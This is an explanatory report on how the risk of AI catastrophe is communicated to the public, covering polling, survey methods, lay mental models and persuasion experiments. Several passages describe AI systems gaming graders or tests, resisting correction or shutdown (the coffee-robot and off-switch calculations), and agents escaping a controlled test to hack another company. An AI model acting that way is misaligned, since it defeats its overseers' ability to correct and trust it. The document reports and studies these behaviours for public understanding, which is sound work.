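# Communicating the Risk of AI Catastrophe: What Persuades, What Backfires and What Is Honest

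## What is being communicated, and how are its effects measured?

Communicating the risk of AI catastrophe means explaining to people outside the field that advanced artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale, either through misuse or by escaping human control. Researchers, AI companies, campaign groups and officials do this for audiences ranging from newspaper readers to legislators. Until recently most of the discussion took place among specialists, but in September 2026 the subject made headlines across the United States. A researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, publicly quit over fears that AI might wipe out humanity, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development,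 while President Trump dismissed the warnings.

### The claims

A warning about misuse concerns a person, group or state that intends mass harm and relies on AI for the skill to carry it out, for instance to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. A warning about loss of control concerns an AI system that acts on goals nobody meant it to have and that people can no longer correct or switch off. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle lead to extinction, the death of all humans. Loss of control could also leave people alive but with no say over their own future. Existential risk is a broader term than extinction risk because it includes this outcome as well.

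Poll questions often combine these claims. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. Its examples were the development of biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, and "blackmailing users". Developing weapons is misuse by people, whereas blackmailing users reads more naturally as something the AI system itself does. Of those surveyed, 63% answered yes, but we can't tell which danger they had in mind.

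Loss of control usually sounds the stranger of the two, and the case for it rests on misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Developers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The measure only approximates what they want, so a system can also score well by flattering the people who grade it or by exploiting a flaw in the test. Developers cannot yet reliably determine what the finished system has learned to pursue. Proponents of the argument add that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to shut the system down, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction. Sceptics doubt that AI systems have goals stable enough for that last step.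 Small-scale failures of control have occurred. OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A large part of the dispute is over how much anyone can infer about catastrophe from such cases.

### Informing and persuading

Communication meant to inform succeeds when people understand the claim, the reasons for it and how unsure the experts are, whatever they conclude. Communication meant to persuade succeeds when people move towards a conclusion the communicator chose beforehand. The same leaflet can serve both purposes, but they can also conflict. In a *Politico* poll of September 2026, 17% of American adults called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy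 humanity* (2026). Hubinger, who was warning of the danger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The two figures cover different periods, but an accurate account of what some worried experts believe might well lower that 17%, which would count as a failure if success were measured only by increased alarm.

### What a message can change

Researchers can measure six kinds of effect. Comprehension is whether people can say what the claim is and why anyone holds it. Stated probability is how likely they say the event is, which people in the field call p(doom) when the event is extinction or something comparable. Concern is how worried they say they are. Salience is how high they rank the issue among important problems. Policy support is whether they favour a given law or restriction. Behaviour is what they do, such as writing to a representative, giving money or voting differently.

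Polls suggest that these effects do not always follow from one another, so a gain in the first may not lead to the last. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in April 2025 and again in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a good amount" went from 47% to 45%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, as The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reported. Opinion worsened without people feeling better informed, though feeling informed is a poor measure of comprehension.

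The gap between probability and salience is wider still. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical as long as people see no effect in their own lives. Another reason is that a person can be very worried about ten issues but can put only two in their top two. A message can therefore raise concern about AI without changing its rank.

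People can also support AI regulation without being very concerned about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, while 25% were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that AI could threaten human survival. At most 14% did not back the standards, so at least one adult in ten supported them despite having little or no concern about that threat. Supporting a policy in a poll also takes less effort than telephoning a legislator, which few people will do unless they think the call might achieve something.

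### How researchers measure the change

The randomised survey experiment is the strongest of the common designs. Researchers assign respondents by lot to read a message or to read nothing (or a text on some unrelated subject), and then put the same questions to everyone. Only chance decides who reads what, so with enough people the groups resemble each other in age, politics and prior worry. The difference between them estimates what the message did:

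effect = average concern among those who read the message − average concern among those who did not

This establishes cause and effect within the survey, but the effect may differ outside it, where people scroll past most of what they see and opponents argue back.

Results can also be distorted by demand effects, which are changes in answers that arise because respondents guess what the researcher wants. Someone who has just read four paragraphs on engineered plagues can easily guess the purpose of a question about AI and danger. To make this harder, researchers can bury the question among others, or ask it days later in what looks like a separate survey. They can also tell a random part of the sample what result they hope for. If those people answer much like everyone else, respondents were probably not just trying to please the researcher.

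Many experiments measure a message's effects minutes after people read it. These effects tend to shrink as people forget the message and hear other news, so a serious test surveys the same respondents again some weeks later. However, the people who respond again may be the ones who already cared about the subject.

A before-and-after survey without a control group is cheaper but provides much weaker evidence. Any change between the two readings could come from the message, the week's news, sampling noise, or the first questionnaire having set people thinking. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026, and that by 1 to 5 October the split was 46% to 45%. If a group had spent September broadcasting warnings, or an AI company had been running advertisements,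 these two readings could not show whether either had caused the shift. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to a probability-based panel in February to March and again in June to July, which makes the trend more trustworthy but still does not identify its cause.

In a MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) test, people repeatedly see small sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling in each. Analysts commonly assume that each message *i* has an appeal *u*ᵢ, and that the chance of someone picking it as the best of a set is exp(*u*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*ⱼ) over all messages *j* in the set. Adding the same constant to every *u* leaves these chances unchanged, so the choices reveal only the differences in appeal between messages. All of the messages might work, or none. Participants are also judging the messages rather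 than reporting a change in their own views, and people tend to find compelling what they already believed.

A dial test has a narrower purpose, which is to help a script's editor find the sentence where approval drops. Participants in a focus group turn a dial up or down to show their approval as they listen to the script. The groups are small, though, and someone who turns the dial up may not have changed any opinion.

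A hypothetical example shows how far a MaxDiff ranking can mislead. Suppose researchers write six messages about AI and have one sample rank them. Each message's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as most compelling, minus the share in which they picked it as least compelling. The researchers then randomly assign 7,000 other people to seven groups of 1,000. Six groups each read a different message, the seventh reads none, and everyone rates their concern about AI catastrophe from 0 to 10. All numbers in the table are made up.

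| Message (invented) | MaxDiff score | Average concern | Change against no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake videos | +0.35 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Job losses | +0.25 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| Attacks on hospital computers | +0.10 | 5.7 | +0.7 |
| An engineered pandemic | −0.05 | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| Loss of control | −0.20 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Human extinction | −0.45 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| No message | none | 5.0 | none |

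The extinction message ranks last by a wide margin, so a campaign relying only on the ranking would drop it. Yet people who read it end up 0.6 points more concerned than those who read nothing. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The extinction message also raises concern more than the jobs message, which ranked second. If the researchers ask again a month later and the difference has shrunk to 0.2, most of the effect has gone, and what remains is too small to distinguish from chance.

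### American opinion in autumn 2026

Headline figures for fear of extinction in 2026 run from 27% to 73%, and much of that spread comes from the wording. *Politico*'s pollster, Public First, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", a total of 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September on whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a wording that makes it easy to express some concern. Its 73% combines those who were "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". From 9 to 13 October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked a probability-based panel of 2,545 adults about several risks of AI, putting some questions to only half the sample. In that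 poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The polls are much closer together without the middling answers. *Politico*'s top two categories total 37%, Quinnipiac's "very concerned" category is 38%, and the ABC figure is 33%. About a third of American adults seem to have a strong form of this fear, and roughly another third will agree to a milder version if a pollster offers one.

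Even the share of people counted as "concerned" varies with how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80% were concerned about AI. From 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and told them to "Select all that apply"; 47% ticked "Concerned" and 54% ticked "Cautious". Naming the technology may matter as well. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 41% were concerned, and only 14% very concerned, that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. That question did not specify AI.

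Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same order in a poll of 2,051 adults on 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and still more worried about misuse. In the ABC poll, extinction drew the fewest "high risk" answers of the five dangers, far behind the hacking of secure computer systems (73%) and the loss of many jobs (65%).

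Polls on AI policy clearly lean towards slowing development, but the level of support depends on the options respondents are given. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". A Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September, found that 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad one. When *Politico* asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Campaigners for a pause could therefore truthfully say that about half the public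 supports one, and their opponents could truthfully say that fewer than a third want development to stop.

None of this had made AI a leading issue by the midterm elections of 3 November. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8 to 12 October which issues mattered most to their vote, and respondents could name several. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. AI's share was only 6% in Jain's survey, partly because September passed between the two surveys, but probably mostly because Jain's respondents could name only two issues. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) similarly found that, of 5,062 adults surveyed between 28 September and 4 October, 73% were very concerned about the price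 of food and consumer goods and half about AI's role in the economy.

Other abstract dangers rank no higher among voters' concerns. In a poll of 2,527 registered voters in early October, 46% named inflation among their top three issues, while 13% named the national debt and government spending. Karlyn Bowman, a veteran scholar of public opinion, said in *Poll* (Rowland, 2026) that people feel prices directly but do not think about the debt in their daily lives. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on 29 October, gives Gallup's ranking, in which the economy, health care and the Iran war came first. Climate change came last of 11 topics, with 29% of registered voters calling it extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. The figure for the construction of data centres, which house the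 computers behind AI, was 30%.

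## How do non-experts imagine AI becoming dangerous?

About a third of American adults strongly fear that AI could end humanity, but the polls don't show how they think it would happen. One person may picture an army of robots and another a terrorist with a chatbot, and both will give the same answer. Anyone explaining the risk needs to know what their audience pictures, because people interpret a new fact through what they already believe.

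### Mapping what people already believe

Researchers in risk communication have a procedure for finding out how non-experts think about a hazard, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set out in their book *Risk Communication* (2002). The procedure rests on the idea of a mental model, which *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory* defines as the set of concepts a person uses to understand a hazard and draw conclusions about it.

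Researchers begin with an expert model, usually a diagram of what causes what. *Communicating Arsenic's Risks*, a project on arsenic in food and water, based its model on interviews with scientists and officials of environmental and health agencies. Researchers then interview laypeople, starting with open questions that don't suggest answers, and compare the responses with the diagram. About 10 to 15 varied people are enough for this round, according to the guidance followed in *Creating Effective, Evidence-Based Video Communication of Public Health Science (COVCOM Study)*, a Norwegian research plan. A questionnaire given to more people then shows how common each belief is. Researchers write a message only after these steps, aiming it at the missing or mistaken beliefs that affect people's decisions, and then test it on new readers.

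Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the interviews are worth doing. It decays within days, so ventilation solves the problem, but Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan found in 1992 that some people thought it contaminated a house permanently. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, even after reading a leaflet full of risk figures. People may also distrust information that conflicts with their existing understanding, according to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* in Issues in Science and Technology.

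No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to AI catastrophe. The first step is to draw an expert model, but there is no single model to draw because experts disagree about whether the catastrophe could happen at all. Researchers could still map the argument for loss of control, since people can understand an argument without accepting it. In that argument, training produces an unintended goal, the AI resists correction, and people notice too late.

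### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists have also studied why some hazards frighten people more than others that kill as many. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic used people's ratings of 81 hazards to map them on two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. A hazard scores high on dread when people feel they have no control over it, when it could kill many people at once, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. It scores high on unfamiliarity when people cannot observe it, when it is new, and when its harm takes a long time to appear.

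Nuclear power is the classic example of a risk that experts and the public judge differently. Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths, whereas the public's also reflected dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation of it.

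By these definitions, loss of control over AI should score near the top on both dimensions because it would be global, deadly and involuntary, and nobody has experienced it. "AI" as a whole is harder to place because many people use a chatbot every week. This makes the word familiar but teaches them nothing about a future system that resists correction, so people who read a message that mentions only "AI" may think of the chatbot. These are inferences from Slovic's definitions, not measurements.

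In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate short statements about what AI will do within ten years. They worked in Slovic's tradition but did not measure dread or unfamiliarity. Each scale runs from −100 to +100. On the expectation scale, −100 means "will not happen", and on the risk scale, a high score means the respondent sees a high risk to themselves.

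| Within ten years, AI ... | Experts' expectation | Public's expectation | Public's view of personal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +42 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | +51 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | +39 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +57 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | +67 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | +68 |

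Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each expert average comes from about 25 people. That is very few, but the 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is too wide to be explained by the sample size. The experts were academics recruited through personal contacts and public email addresses, and 11 of them claimed only basic knowledge of AI. They do not represent the researchers at AI companies who have warned of extinction.

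On average, the public expected AI to escape human control more than they expected it to become conscious or hostile, so at least some of them must imagine a loss of control without hostility. They also rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than AI supervising their private lives. Destruction is the worse outcome, so they were presumably also considering how likely each seemed. Communicators therefore can't assume that someone who sees "low risk" has failed to grasp the stakes.

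Members of the public who saw AI as more useful also tended to see it as less risky (a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts). Slovic and others have found this pattern for many technologies. People may judge risk partly by whether they like the technology, or those who see less risk may feel freer to enjoy its benefits.

### What people say in their own words

Open questions better reveal what people picture, because respondents have to name the danger themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes.

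When YouGov offered the British public a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI, even though respondents seem to have chosen about two causes each rather than three. Rethink Priorities suggests two speculative explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI unprompted but find it plausible once someone mentions it. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down. Both surveys predate the headlines of September 2026. The coders also put "robots" and "AI" in the same category, so it is unclear what those 9% had in mind.

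An earlier American study by the same organisation asked people why they disagreed with a 2023 statement on AI risk. The statement, signed by many AI researchers and company heads, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,101 people recruited online, 342 disagreed. Researchers sorted their explanations by theme, sometimes assigning several themes to one answer. The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more, while 23% denied that AI would cause extinction and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. Fewer than 9% said that AI would stay under human control, 5% said that it was not capable of such harm, 3% said that the idea was science fiction, and only two people objected that AI has no body.

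These figures should worry anyone who usually begins a talk by explaining that AI doesn't need a body. The most common objection was about priorities, which the statement had prompted by naming two other dangers. Younger people raised it much more often than older people (43% against 28%), frequently with climate change in mind. However, the researchers didn't analyse the comments of people who agreed with the statement, some of whom may have agreed because they pictured killer robots. People's stated reasons may also be justifications they came up with afterwards.

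People who do worry about AI often have harms other than a machine takeover in mind. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason. The most common answer, at 27%, was that AI weakens human abilities and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% control, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. Answers about control did not always refer to a takeover. One man in that category wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about government.

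The same worry about human decline appears in the autumn 2026 polls. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Some researchers, including Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that humanity could lose its say over the future by handing over one decision after another, without any single system seizing power. People who worry about depending on AI already accept much of that argument, so their worry may be a better starting point than robots for explaining loss of control.

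A Quinnipiac University poll found that more people feared humans misusing AI than feared autonomous agents, which fits these answers, but the poll made people who feared both choose one. People can also imagine misuse without changing how they think about machines. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that roughly eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. They may not all imagine losing control in the same way, though.

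### Which pictures block which step

Some people picture a conscious robot that hates or resents humanity. They can easily imagine catastrophe, but they overlook that a system could do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. They may then look for the wrong warning signs and feel reassured by a polite chatbot, or by a philosopher's argument that computers can't be conscious. The German averages suggest that this picture is less widespread than communicators tend to assume.

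A nearly opposite picture is the obedient tool, a computer that does only what someone programs or tells it to do. In the American study, some people who rejected the 2023 statement said that AI couldn't act without a human instruction, or that it was already under control because it refuses to produce illegal content. This picture can explain misuse, since a tool obeys criminals too, but it doesn't explain how training could produce goals that nobody intended. To understand that risk, people need to learn that developers train a system rather than write out its behaviour, so it can cause harm that nobody instructed it to cause.

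The idea that an AI can be unplugged reassures even someone who accepts that its goals might be wrong. This is partly right, because AI systems run on physical computers that somebody owns. But unplugging an AI works only if people notice the problem in time, know where every copy is running and can manage without the system. A hospital or power company that depended on it might hesitate to shut it down. A communicator who says "it would stop you" makes the machine sound magical, whereas a listener can think through these three conditions. People disagree about whether future systems would cause all three to fail.

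Among people who rejected the statement, judging AI by what it can do today was more common than any belief about obedience. Many of them treated "it can't do that now" as reason enough not to act now. They leave out how fast AI's abilities are growing and how long safeguards take to build, which an explanation of misalignment won't tell them.

### What science fiction contributes

Communicators often blame films for how non-experts imagine AI becoming dangerous. *Scary Robots* (Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, 2019) surveyed the British public and found that 25% thought AI meant robots. In October 2026, Boston 25 News quoted Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, who brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots and added that "people relate to that". But his own chief worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

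For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related fields in 2020. The scholars complained that popular stories present AI as either a cure for everything or a menace, which they thought distracted people from what the technology can do. These are experts' opinions about the public, and the study did not measure any effect on audiences. The influence of films is hard to isolate because people who already find robots frightening may remember those films better. Only 3% dismissed the 2023 statement as science fiction, which also suggests that people rarely reject the risk for that reason, though some may think it without saying so.

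Films sometimes get the argument for AI risk right. In *Terminator 2*, the military system Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down, which is close to what researchers mean by resistance to correction. Viewers are more likely to remember the skeletal metal robots than the reason for the attack.

### The paperclip maximiser

Specialists tell their own stories to replace these pictures, but no published experiment appears to have tested what people understand after hearing one. Researchers have compared how convincing people find different arguments, but someone can find a story convincing and still misunderstand it. Researchers could run a simple test by telling people a story, asking them why the machine did harm, and then asking whether a more intelligent machine would have been safer. So far, the evidence that people misread these stories comes mainly from published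 critics, who are not typical listeners.

The best-known story comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom imagines a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In the essay this comes about because well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing its goals. The passage takes only a few sentences, and the reasoning spelled out has these parts:

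1. A system can be extremely good at reaching goals whatever those goals are, so high intelligence does not guarantee sensible or kind ones.
2. This system's goal has no upper limit, so it never has enough paperclips.
3. More materials and energy mean more paperclips. So does staying switched on, and so does keeping the goal unchanged, because a system with a new goal would make fewer.
4. People use materials and energy and might interfere, and nothing in the goal gives any weight to their survival.
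5. The system is powerful enough to overcome human resistance.
6. It therefore destroys humanity without any wish to harm anyone.

The story is meant to show that a system can be intelligent without having good values, and that an indifferent system can be as deadly as a hateful one. It is not evidence that anyone will build such a system. The fifth premise in particular is an assumption, and most of the argument about real AI is about whether the first, third and fifth premises would hold in practice.

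Many listeners conclude that the machine must be stupid. Steven Pinker, a psychologist and prominent sceptic, made a version of this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that a system brilliant enough to take over the world would surely understand what its makers meant. Proponents reply that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. People know that evolution shaped the sex drive for reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. The reply shows that a clever system could have a foolish goal, but the objection has become more tempting because modern chatbots plainly understand ordinary requests. The disagreement is then about whether training that teaches a system what people want also makes it pursue what they want, which no thought experiment can answer.

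Pinker also doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine would give it control of the planet without testing it. The paperclip story doesn't address this objection either. To answer it, a communicator has to discuss competition between companies and how well tests predict behaviour.

Some people take Bostrom's paperclip story as a literal forecast and find it ridiculous, though he picked a trivial product to show that the goal could be anything. A more realistic goal, such as company profit, avoids this problem, but the audience may then hear a familiar story about greedy executives, which is misuse again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, has objected that the factory version wrongly has someone asking for paperclips. On his account, the developers train for something sensible, and the system ends up pursuing some meaningless pattern instead. Some writers now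 say "squiggle maximiser" to make this clear, a term that is more accurate about training but means nothing to a newcomer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers capping the goal, which seems like another easy fix. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. This answers a listener who proposes a cap, but it also makes the machine sound obsessive, and someone who already thinks the machine is stupid will probably become more convinced.

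### Midas, coffee and gorillas

In other stories, the mistake is in the request. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Both stories are short, and neither involves robots. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who helped found the study of automatic control, used the apprentice in a 1960 article on machines that pursue goals. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, uses Midas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

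The stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice are meant to show that people cannot list everything they care about. But listeners may naturally conclude that the wish should be worded more carefully, and still picture AI as an obedient tool. Both stories also end reassuringly. In Ovid's version the god Bacchus lets Midas wash the power away in a river, and in Goethe's poem the old sorcerer comes home and stops the broom. A speaker who uses either story to warn about AI catastrophe needs to add that nobody could undo the mistake.

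Russell's coffee robot deals with the off switch. A robot has the single goal of fetching coffee, and it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance that someone will press the switch is *p*, and disabling the switch costs the robot *c* in time and effort. Then:

value of leaving the switch alone = 1 − *p*

value of disabling it = 1 − *c*

Disabling the switch is the better choice whenever *c*, the value lost by disabling it, is smaller than *p*, the chance of interruption. If *p* is 5% and *c* is 0.01, the expected value is 0.95 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. The calculation involves no fear of death, but people who hear about it may easily assume one and conclude that the robot has developed a survival instinct.

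Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, objected in a public exchange with Russell in 2019 that only very foolish designers would build a robot with such a goal and no safeguards. He said they could add a penalty for harming people and correct problems as they appeared. Russell answers that designers would have to foresee every harmful shortcut, and that a more capable system would find those they had missed. He compares this with tax law, where governments have spent centuries closing loopholes. LeCun's objection still limits what the story can show, because the conclusion follows only if a system single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal, and sceptics doubt that today's systems do.

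*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, proposes designing the robot so that it doesn't know whether its plan has a positive or a negative value, *U*, for the human. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the human decide, the human will allow good plans and stop bad ones, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than either alternative. If *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6. The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain about *U*, and it can also disappear if the human often judges wrongly. This version is useful for a lay audience because it attributes the danger to a machine's certainty about its goal, which makes readers less likely to imagine a survival instinct.

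Russell calls the question of how people could keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves "the gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival depends on what humans decide, because humans are better at planning and cooperation. The comparison doesn't involve a goal or instruction, and it works against the idea that danger requires malice, since people have driven gorillas towards extinction mostly by clearing forest and hunting, without hating them.

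Unlike the other stories, the gorilla comparison also invites the reply that gorillas never designed humans, whereas people are designing AI and can choose what to build. This is a fair objection to treating the comparison as a prediction, but a weaker one to Russell's narrower point, because designing something helps only if the designers can tell what they have made. A listener may also conclude that a superior intelligence would look after us, because humans now spend money protecting gorillas. But that protection depends on some humans happening to care about gorillas, which the gorillas did nothing to bring about.

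## Which arguments about AI catastrophe change minds?

Researchers have tested only a few arguments about AI catastrophe on the public, mostly in small studies. The results suggest that reading an article or attending a talk can lead people to rate the danger higher, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence on which argument works best, and almost none on whether people act differently afterwards.

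### Ten arguments and one about music

The widest comparison is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts. It covers four polls of about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants gave their p(doom), here meaning the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of 11 short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again. One of the 11 was a control. Its heading introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, like the others, but the text argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

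In the main poll, the ten real arguments raised p(doom) by about 1.3 percentage points on average. After reading, 65% of people gave the same p(doom) as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. Among 500 people, that is roughly 100 rises and 75 falls. If each change had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

The music text did poorly at raising p(doom), but two of the real arguments did worse. Participants also rated it the third most compelling of the 11, though all the average ratings were between 2 and 3. Some may have agreed that AI will change music and rated the text highly without noticing that this doesn't threaten humanity. High ratings in this poll were a poor guide to whether an argument had changed anyone's estimate.

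Three arguments did best at raising p(doom), and AI Impacts describes them as about normal human processes getting out of hand. One was that people could use AI to make catastrophic weapons or other tools. Another was that AI could speed events up until nobody could steer them. The third was that people want different things, so whoever gained vast power might choose a future that everyone else would hate. Arguments about machines as a new kind of agent ranked lower, including a version of Russell's gorilla comparison. This order fits the polls in which Americans worry more about misuse than about AI acting alone. But only about 45 people read each argument, and on a typical one around nine raised their p(doom) and seven lowered it, so a few different participants could have changed the order.

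The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although AI Impacts thinks it is the argument people use most in public. The text told participants that experts put a substantial chance, for example 5%, on human extinction. Half the participants had initially put the chance at 11% or more, and one reader of the results suggested that the experts' lower figure may have led them to reduce their estimates.

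Expert opinion did much better in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, which gave 100 Americans one of four texts to read. Of the 25 who read about experts' views, 20 said the text had made them more concerned and none said it had made them less concerned. However, Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, instead of measuring concern before and after. The answer options included three degrees of "more" and only one of "less", and no group read an unrelated text for comparison. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends or relatives.

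Across Wilson's four texts, 79% of people reported more concern and 81% reported more support for federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest on concern, at 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, and a text on machines that take their goals literally scored lowest, at 1.24. Differences that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if the texts worked equally well. People also spent longest on the story, so any advantage could come from its length.

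The way people entered their answers may matter as much as the argument. AI Impacts had some participants move a slider, some type a number and some press a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who used buttons gave a much lower initial p(doom), perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. The average change of 1.3 points combines all three formats and depends on which number the analyst assigns to each button's range.

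### When people also hear the objections

Participants in AI Impacts' main poll read only the case for worry. In the first round, the group also listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments.

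A split of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be luck, since 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about once in 80 tries. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, and the first round had just 40 people. It is also unclear whether participants weighed the counterarguments or merely noticed that some existed. One reader proposed following each counterargument with a reply, which would help separate these explanations.

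Something close to that proposal happened on stage at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI.

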